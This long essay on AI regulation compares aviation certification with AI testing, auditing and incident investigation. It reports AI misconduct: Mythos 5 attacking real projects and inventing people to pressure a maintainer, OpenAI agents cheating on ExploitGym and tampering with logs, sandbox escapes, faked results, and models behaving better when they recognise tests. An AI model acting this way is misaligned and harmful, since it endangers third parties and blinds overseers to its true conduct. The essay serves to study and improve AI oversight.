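Axios reports that critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the biggest companies from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. Their chief executives' enthusiasm for regulation makes the fear reasonable.

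Proponents usually reply that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exclude most start-ups. *Certified Safe* treats the burden on small firms as a shallow problem. Khan answers that the requirements would still act as a tollbooth for any start-up trying to join the leaders.

The exemptions also create a safety problem. Suppose a start-up spends $200 million on research, earns $50 million a year and trains an extremely capable model. Anthropic's framework would exempt the company. Hassabis's would cover it, because he defines a frontier model by its test scores, but the start-up would then face the same process as Google. Such cases may become more common as training gets more efficient. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside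 a neural network, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, but it would remove some of the protection for small companies.

Large companies could also influence the content of the rules. Khan points out that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise, which in AI means the leading developers. She recommends the normal American procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and gives reasons for its decision. Smaller competitors could then object, but the procedure is slow and could hardly keep up with Hassabis's quarterly revisions.

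Small aircraft manufacturers such as Buhl obtained certificates in the first year of federal rules, although the procedure favoured firms that built in quantity. Whether a small AI developer could do the same would depend heavily on the price of an evaluation and who paid for it. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint does not settle who would pay.

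## Aviation practices that AI testing can adopt

The 2026 proposals would give governments new powers over AI developers but few reliable tests on which to base decisions. Aviation's tests grew out of several working practices that AI testers could copy. Each practice depended on certain conditions, such as owners who would lend their aeroplanes or pilots who knew what they wanted, and only some of these conditions exist in AI.

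### Laboratories that measure before anyone writes rules

By early 1941 NACA had measured how 16 aeroplanes handled, before the Navy or the Army had a comprehensive specification for handling. It could do this because the Army and private companies supplied the aeroplanes.

AI developers also lend their models voluntarily, at least for now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had tested more than 30 by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI's access is also voluntary.

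Legislators who want to restrict a closed model because of its hacking skill can already use some of the results to estimate how long the restriction would matter. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and CAISI also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

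The methods for testing AI are less settled. In 2025 public institutes from several countries tested AI agents together, mainly to find out how the method affected the result. AISI said earlier joint exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". NACA flew its Stinson monoplane in 1937 for a similar reason, to try out a list of requirements, several of which turned out to be wrong. The AI institutes are probably at about that stage. NACA needed another three and a half years to produce figures that designers could use, and the aeroplanes it was measuring stayed in service for years.

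The institutes could publish more quickly, as NACA did. Until the end of 2025, AISI mostly shared its results with the government and the companies. NACA also issued its main report confidentially at first, during the war, but outside engineers couldn't check the requirements or design to them until they had the text.

### Comparing instruments with expert judgement

NACA's engineers compared their instrument records with pilots' opinions and based their requirements on the measurements that matched the opinions. They needed good gauges and pilots experienced enough to recognise a bad aeroplane.

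Like aircraft gauges, AI's thousands of benchmarks need to be checked against what they are meant to measure, but the people who build them often skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for "construct validity", which means that a benchmark's score reflects the ability it claims to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers describing the benchmarks offered any evidence of this, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

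An exam that suits its original purpose can be a poor test of AI models. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The benchmarks counted in these percentages lacked evidence, but they were not necessarily wrong. The papers all date from 2024 or earlier, and practice may have improved since. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

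METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has run a comparison very similar to NACA's. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which a program marks each solution by running tests on the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 solutions by AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which.

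The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated marker. Many rejected solutions were merely badly written, but some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

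The gap is too large to be chance, although its exact size is less certain. The 68% comes from about 32 acceptances out of 47, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 25% would have an adjusted score of 46% if the true rate were 54%, and 31% if it were 80%.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would have revised the code after the maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

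Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw on the history of testing in aerospace, medicine and road transport. They recommend using what is learned after a system's release to correct the tests done before release. For example, if users often misunderstand working code written by an AI system, testers should start to measure how easy the code is to read. Aviation engineers learned that they could tell little about how hard a pilot was working from the aeroplane's flight path, but most AI tests still leave out the user. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

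Test results are easier to check against expert judgment in software, which has many experienced maintainers. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control, so people testing for that risk have plenty of measurements but can't check them against the judgment of experts equivalent to test pilots.

### Severe cases and a margin

In 1916 German engineers reduced all the ways of flying an aeroplane to four load cases, and later American rules required aeroplanes to withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load. This worked because engineers knew roughly which conditions were worst and could measure the loads in flight.

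AI testers also have some severe test cases. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. One, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Testers have much more trouble with the margin, because they need to know how much better a model could perform than it did in the test.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured one source of this error. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of them. AISI varied this limit and calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million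 tokens.

A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens and applied a safety factor of 1.5 would have estimated a time horizon of three hours, but the correct factor was about seven. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a factor based on last year's models would be too small for this year's. The Germans had a similar problem with their fixed factor of 5, which provided less real margin as aeroplanes got faster.

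AISI solves this by looking for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens stop helping the model to solve harder tasks. This is better than a fixed multiplier because testers measure the allowance each model needs. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, so testers need no extra allowance.

The method may become too expensive for long hacking tasks. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the testers know only that the model can score at least that high.

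In envelope expansion, flight testers begin in conditions where they trust their predictions, move outwards one step at a time, and use the results to set operating limits. O'Connor describes the practice in *The Right Stuff for AI*, drawing on his time as an Air Force flight test engineer. An AI developer could similarly cap the tokens that a customer may use on one task and raise the cap in steps, though customers might get round it by splitting the task up.

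The number of tokens is only one thing that can make a score misleading. AISI points out that better prompts and tools can improve a model after training, and that bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving it. Cheating instead raises scores, because an agent that finds a shortcut gets credit for a skill it has not shown. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. No single multiplier can correct scores that may be either too low or too high, so testers also have to read what the agent did.

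### Retesting after a change

When an American manufacturer revised one drawing in the 1930s, its other drawings stayed approved. This was safe as long as engineers could tell which parts a change affected. They could tell, for example, that a new tail wheel would not weaken the wing. Alp lists earlier findings of compliance among the evidence that aviation regulators accept.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra examples, has no such boundary. It can alter any of the model's weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour has changed. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight models of proteins whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but the protection might not survive fine-tuning. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about a version that somebody else has retrained.

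An updated model may behave better or worse than the version it replaces. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did. But AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use. A model's behaviour can also change with the wording of a request. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the phrasing of harmful requests switched leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

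An accident at AISI showed the danger of giving a new model old permissions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. The institute gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm.

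AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Change control for AI should therefore cover the test arrangements as well as the model, so that the laboratory decides again what each new model can access.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's management, at regular intervals and review the AI system after a new release or a serious incident. They would use automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day. They would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of those assumptions stopped being true. An aviation approval, by contrast, usually stands unless somebody shows that a change affects it.

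The stricter presumption suits AI, because nobody can show without testing that a change to the weights is harmless. But the testing takes time. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, so a four-week assessment would have used up 40% of that model's time as the latest version. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of tests after every change, and the full set whenever the results of the short set changed. The short set would still miss any change in behaviour that it did not test for.

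### Investigators with no stake in the answer

The Air Safety Board of 1938 did not write the safety rules or run the radio beams that guided aircraft, so it had no work of its own to defend when it investigated a crash. The law also gave it control of the wreckage.

Outside investigators of AI incidents are partly independent, but they depend on the company for access. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked there for a total of six days.

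According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. Investigators of AI incidents rely on logs much as crash investigators rely on wreckage, so the attempted tampering threatened the inquiry as well as the test.

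OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident and could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report praised them but objected to the company's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted OpenAI to offer the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, has by law. The objection is fair, although the Air Safety Board's predecessors were less independent. The investigators of the 1935 crash that killed Senator Cutting worked for the agency that ran the radio beams.

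In July, METR had already made a stronger proposal, that developers track incidents systematically and outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers could study the training data of the models involved and run those models again. Crash investigators can't do the same with a wrecked aircraft. The engineers at Farnborough had to test a different Comet from the ones that crashed, and its cabin lasted much longer. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, although its answers can vary from run to run.

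The Decoder reports that METR has also documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, faked results and actions that users did not want. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not unique. But they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many hours the agents worked. American aviation records became useful for calculating accident rates once the law required owners to report accidents, including minor ones, but the new state AI laws require reports only of critical incidents.

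METR might not be the right permanent investigator, because it also assesses models before release. It published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. If a model it had assessed later caused serious harm, METR would have to judge its own work. AISI was already in that position when it investigated its own accident, and it said it intended to have METR review the findings. The two bodies can check each other for now, but a separate investigator would be safer.

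### Outside auditors and how much they take on trust

The FAA lets manufacturers' engineers approve minor design changes on its behalf. The engineers apply a written standard, and the FAA can check their work and revoke their authority. American AI auditors have no comparable standard, and no regulator has approval powers to delegate to them.

Brundage and colleagues start with private auditors, who would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's result.

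| Level | Length | What the auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
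| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At level 2 they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 3 they can examine any part of the company, and at level 4 they assume the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 if enough investment began soon. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

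METR has tried part of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the companies' most capable internal models and confidential information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing.

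METR's assessment does not fit neatly into any of the levels. Four weeks is short for level 2, but level 1 covers a single system and METR looked inside four companies. All four let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, which is good evidence that voluntary audits can do more than reassure, although the assessment gave no one the power to make the companies respond.

If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, auditing the five major American developers would cost about $5 million, very little for companies of that size. For a start-up earning $50 million a year, the same audit would cost 2% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such supervision was one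 of the conditions of delegation in aviation, but AI auditors would still need a written standard.

### A draft requirement for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants approval for an AI agent that writes and changes software for customers. A regulator might limit how often the agent takes unauthorised actions, such as altering another project's code or deceiving a person. In the form of an airworthiness rule, the requirement could look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

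| Entry | Draft requirement | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The agent has the tools and token limit that customers will get, and a simulated internet. A quarter of the tasks have no permitted solution. | Partial. AISI's agents misbehaved with open internet access and, in some runs, instructions that made the task seem impossible. Nobody has shown that these are the worst conditions. |
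| Measure | The share of runs with at least one unauthorised action, according to automatic scans and experts who do not know which model they are reviewing. | Partial. AISI used scans and experts, but a regulator would need to know how often they miss something. |
| Limit | No more than 1 run in 1,000. | None. |
| Margin | The tests must support a rate three times lower, 1 in 3,000, with 95% confidence. | Statistics can supply the confidence but not the factor of three. |
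| Retest trigger | New weights, fine-tuning, a new tool or permission, a higher token limit, or a serious incident in service. | Partial. Such changes can matter, but nobody knows which ones are small enough to ignore. |

By the 3 ÷ n rule, the developer would need 9,000 runs without an unauthorised action to pass. If one unauthorised action occurred, the developer would need about 14,000 runs. Even if none of AISI's 122 runs had included an unauthorised action, they would have supported only a claim that the rate was below about 1 in 41. Each run would also have to start from a fresh copy of the simulated internet. In AISI's accident, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public website, so those runs were not independent.

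Testers need all 9,000 runs only to approve a good agent, because a bad one would fail much sooner. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%, included an unauthorised action. At that rate, which is more than 200 times the draft limit, 20 independent runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one unauthorised action.

The lack of a measure is probably the easiest gap to fill. Testers could plant unauthorised actions in the records and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers found only half, the regulator would double the observed rate. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once accepted, so it would be unwise to assume that experts agree.

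The acceptable probability of failure depends on how much harm people will accept, so experiments cannot determine it. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set this probability and the conditions of use, and a statistical test to check each system against them. A later test against the same figures would either confirm or invalidate the certificate. They find that no major regulatory framework has set such a probability. Their own test would not be enough for this scheme, because it does not cover deliberate attacks and relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold.

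Aviation derived its target of one failure in a billion hours from the accident record, and AI has no comparable record. A customer who gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day would see up to ten unauthorised actions a day under the draft limit. That might be tolerable if the agent only read files it should have left alone, but not if it attacked another company. The rule would need a limit for each degree of harm, much as the standard for airborne software has levels from A to E.

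The factor of three has to cover everything that makes unauthorised actions more common in ordinary use than in the test, including the chance that a model recognises the test and behaves better in it. The American factor of safety of 1.5 also began as an opinion, but engineers could compare it with the loads that pilots had already put on their aeroplanes. A regulator could start collecting similar evidence by requiring developers to monitor their agents in service and report the rate of unauthorised actions alongside the test result. Comparing the two rates across several agents would show whether a factor of three was enough.

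## Where the comparison with aviation fails

Better data could improve the draft requirement for a coding agent, but some objections to copying aviation would remain however much data a regulator collected. The most serious is that some AI failures might not allow a second attempt, and the comparison with aviation fails entirely for those risks. Three other objections each rule out copying one aviation practice: models can recognise tests, people deliberately search for weaknesses, and a model can do harm before its release. The remaining objections are that the theory behind AI is weak, models have no fixed use, and they stay in service only briefly. These make aviation's methods less effective for AI, but not useless.

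### Extending a test result to ordinary use

Engineers can trust a ground test of a wing because the same physics applies in the laboratory and in the air. A wing that holds 9,000 kilograms of sand will hold about the same load in a turn, and engineers can calculate which turns produce that load. Nobody can make this kind of prediction from a test of a language model. If the model refuses one request for help with a weapon, testers have no theory for working out which other wordings it will refuse.

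AI developers accept that this is a problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be "safety cases", full arguments from evidence about how large a risk is, but OpenAI treats this as a distant goal. It expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

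Developers can partly make up for the missing theory by measuring how well their tests predict behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for four of OpenAI's models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

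Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the real one, and engineers can probably reduce those differences.

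An error of that size would be unacceptable for a wing with a factor of safety of 1.5. But aviation's tests have also been badly wrong. De Havilland's test section lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, roughly 14 times as many as the Comet that broke up near Elba. The difference is that the engineers at Farnborough could find out why the test result was so far off, because they understood how metal stretches and cracks.

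Statistical methods are also easiest to check on small networks, where exact calculation is possible and they are least needed. Levy and Perl describe a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, in which their preferred test and an exact calculation differed by less than 1%. Nobody can do the exact calculation for a frontier model, so a regulator would have to trust the statistics without that check. The weakness of AI theory is therefore a matter of degree, and it leaves AI testers with larger errors than aircraft engineers, especially for rare failures.

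### Models that recognise a test

A wing bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model's input can contain clues that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it detects those clues, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured how obvious the clues are. They collected three kinds of records from GPT-5.2: real conversations, simulated ones made by their own method, and ordinary tests of coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each record and judged whether it came from a test. They correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of ordinary test, and mistook 5.38% of the real conversations for tests. Much of the evidence was in the format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 had also sometimes remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.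 It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the cheating and scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

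These experiments asked the models directly, so they show what models can notice, not what they notice unprompted or whether it changes their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers tested whether models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model.
- In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because the episodes that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways.
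- Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise artificial situations. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.
- Experimenters have also inserted suspicions of a test into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and found that the answers changed little.

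A model that recognises a test may also misjudge what the testers want. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it should perhaps refuse a dangerous instruction to pour a liquid, but then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour, and did so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

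Even a modest change in behaviour could ruin a measurement. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1% of the tasks it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.11%, but the rate in use will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. The factor of three in the draft requirement would not cover the difference.

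Making the test more like real use is the best remedy so far. The copies of GPT-5.2 flagged at most 14% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones. If the agent in the example recognized 14% of simulated tasks as tests, testers would measure a rate of 0.87%, close to the true figure.

Agents are harder to fool than chatbots because they use tools whose responses depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools and gave it the original conversation, the saved code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared pairs of records, one real and one imitation, and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had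 none of these resources.

A simulation cannot copy a situation that has not yet happened. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model with this information could reasonably suspect it was being tested, however realistic the details.

Testing also has a logical limit, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test produces the same test record as one that always behaves well. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that behaviour in tests cannot, in general, establish how a model will behave in use. The paper reports attempts to remove information about testing from inside the model, with results that vary between model families. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models'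 reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. That decision was sensible. When a model can recognize tests, its good behavior in a staged test is not a sound reason to approve it. Tests of skill are less affected, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, although it may hide one it has.

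### People who search for weaknesses

Strengthening a wing does not make gusts stronger, but people who want to misuse a model adapt to its safeguards and can try thousands of approaches with little effort.

Suppose one in 100,000 wordings of a request gets a dangerous answer from an AI model. Somebody who tries one random wording has a 0.001% chance of getting that answer, but somebody who uses a program to try 100,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one wording that works. If that person publishes it, everyone else can succeed on the first attempt. The failure rate that testers measured with random wordings would have been correct, but almost useless for predicting how often people would get the dangerous answer.

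In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Until then, he writes, everyone had accepted that experts could jailbreak any model if they cared enough. The withdrawal resembled the grounding of the Fokker F-10A in 1931, when owners could fit counterweights to the ailerons and inspect the glue. The air did not adapt to those measures, but attackers look for another jailbreak after a developer blocks one.

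Aviation's failure rates also exclude deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl note that the rates are based on the assumption that failures are natural, random events. A flight-control system can therefore meet its target of one failure in a billion hours and still be vulnerable to a saboteur. This omission is reasonable for aircraft, because other people guard the airport, but it would be serious for an AI model that anyone can reach over the internet.

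A regulator could instead require that an attack take a minimum amount of effort. For example, five expert teams might each get 100 hours to find a jailbreak that works on the majority of dangerous requests. If all five failed, comparable teams would probably need longer. The result would depend heavily on the teams' skill and would go out of date as attackers' tools improved, so the approval would need an expiry date. The regulator would still set the pass mark before the test, and developers would still report weaknesses that appeared later. Deliberate misuse prevents the regulator from certifying a rate for failures that somebody is trying to cause, but not for other failures.

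### A model without a fixed use

An aircraft's certificate sets operating limits, but customers use the same language model to write poems, repair software and answer medical questions, and they find uses that its developer never considered. Nobody could list all the conditions that a certificate for every use would need.

Changes in use may matter less for ordinary conversation than this suggests. When Williams and colleagues allowed for differences between the test system and the real one, using older conversations threw their worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But they warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to a new kind of tool.

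A regulator could certify a use instead of a model. Anthropic already offers one model as both Fable and Mythos and enforces different limits on each. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older, weaker model answers instead. A regulator could certify Fable for the public and Mythos for named laboratories, much as American authorities in the 1930s set a separate weight limit for crop dusters.

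Such a certificate is useful only to the extent that its limits can be enforced. A pilot can check an airspeed limit by reading an instrument, but a program that screens requests has to estimate what the user intends. Screening also changes with each version. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. A regulator would need to test that claim as carefully as it tests the model. Nobody can enforce these limits on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

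AI standards need a separate rule for new uses of an approved system. Zietsman describes DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use during certification. A tool's approval lapses if the conditions around it change, unless the applicant shows that the new conditions are equivalent. American drug regulators have a more flexible rule for medical AI. The manufacturer defines in advance which changes it may make and what level of performance would require a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree beforehand that giving a system a calculator needs no new approval, but giving it access to a customer's bank account does.

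AI products therefore differ in how fixed their use is. Certifying a specific use works well for a narrow product, such as the automatic brakes in Levy and Perl's case study. It works tolerably for a closed model with enforced limits and badly for an assistant that customers can connect to anything.

### Short periods of service

Downer attributes the reliability of airliners largely to long experience with designs that change slowly. By contrast, Anthropic replaced its AI model Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks. An AI model may leave service before anyone discovers its rarer faults, and the next model may have different ones.

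Tests before release cannot rule out rare failures, which add up when a model is heavily used. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure. By the rule of three (3 ÷ n), its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If customers then send it a million similar requests a day, up to about 300 failures a day would still be consistent with the test result.

But a million requests a day also produce evidence quickly. One day without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 3 in a million, and ten weeks would lower it to about 1 in 23 million. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take more than eight years at that volume, but only three days for a service with a billion requests a day. No aircraft fleet can accumulate service experience that fast, although a request is not equivalent to a flight hour.

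A developer can use this speed to limit the harm while it learns, starting with 1% of customers, or 10,000 requests a day. At the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, that would mean three failures a day instead of 300 at full release. Ten days without a failure would add 100,000 clean requests and lower the bound to 3 in 110,000. The developer could then serve 10% of customers and still expect no more than about three failures a day. After another ten clean days, it could release the system to all customers with the same expected limit on daily failures. The two stages would take 20 days, a large part of a ten-week service life, but flight testers expand an aircraft's operating limits in much the same way.

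The calculation depends on noticing every failure. If the developer checks only 1% of a million requests, a day in service provides no more evidence than the original 10,000 tests. Some failures also take time to appear. A hidden error in a program may do no harm for months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million. The chance is about 10%, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce one such failure every ten days on average.

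Some of the record does carry over to the next model. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Their forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. Developers, like aircraft manufacturers, can therefore learn something from an older model's service, at least about common faults. They could not have learned about calculator hacking from earlier models, because it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

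AI systems spend less time in service than aircraft, but this is a difference of degree, and AI may even have the advantage with common failures. For rare or delayed failures, there is not yet a substitute for the experience that aviation accumulates slowly.

### Failures that might not allow a second attempt

The crash at Fort Myer in 1908 killed one person. In the worst year for American airlines between 1927 and 1940, 61 people died. The industry survived each accident, and engineers could correct the fault. Load cases, fatigue tests and independent investigation all came about partly because people died under earlier rules that were inadequate.

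Some AI failures could be much larger than a plane crash. A model might help somebody create a pandemic, or people might permanently lose control of powerful systems. It would be unacceptable to rely on a disaster that killed millions to learn what a standard should require, and after a permanent loss of control nobody would be able to write one. Amodei, who wants to copy the FAA, accepts that later systems may look more like nuclear material than aeroplanes.

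This has not happened, so there is no direct evidence of how likely it is. The evidence from 2026 is about abilities that could contribute to it. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview could have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's restricted release of the model was rather like an experimental permit, which gives pilots limited permission to fly an aircraft without a full certificate. Such a release works for software because defenders can repair a flaw before attackers use it, but people cannot repair the human body's weakness to a new virus so quickly.

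Even if large failures usually follow smaller ones, regulators can't count on a minor incident to warn them. They should collect such warnings when they occur. In December 1939 the Air Safety Board learned from a propeller that struck a pilot without killing him. AI developers can likewise learn from the attack on Hugging Face and from AISI's accident with open internet access, neither of which is known to have killed anyone. But there would be no minor incidents to study if a model behaved well until it had a real chance of escaping, or if a terrorist group used a model successfully on its first attempt.

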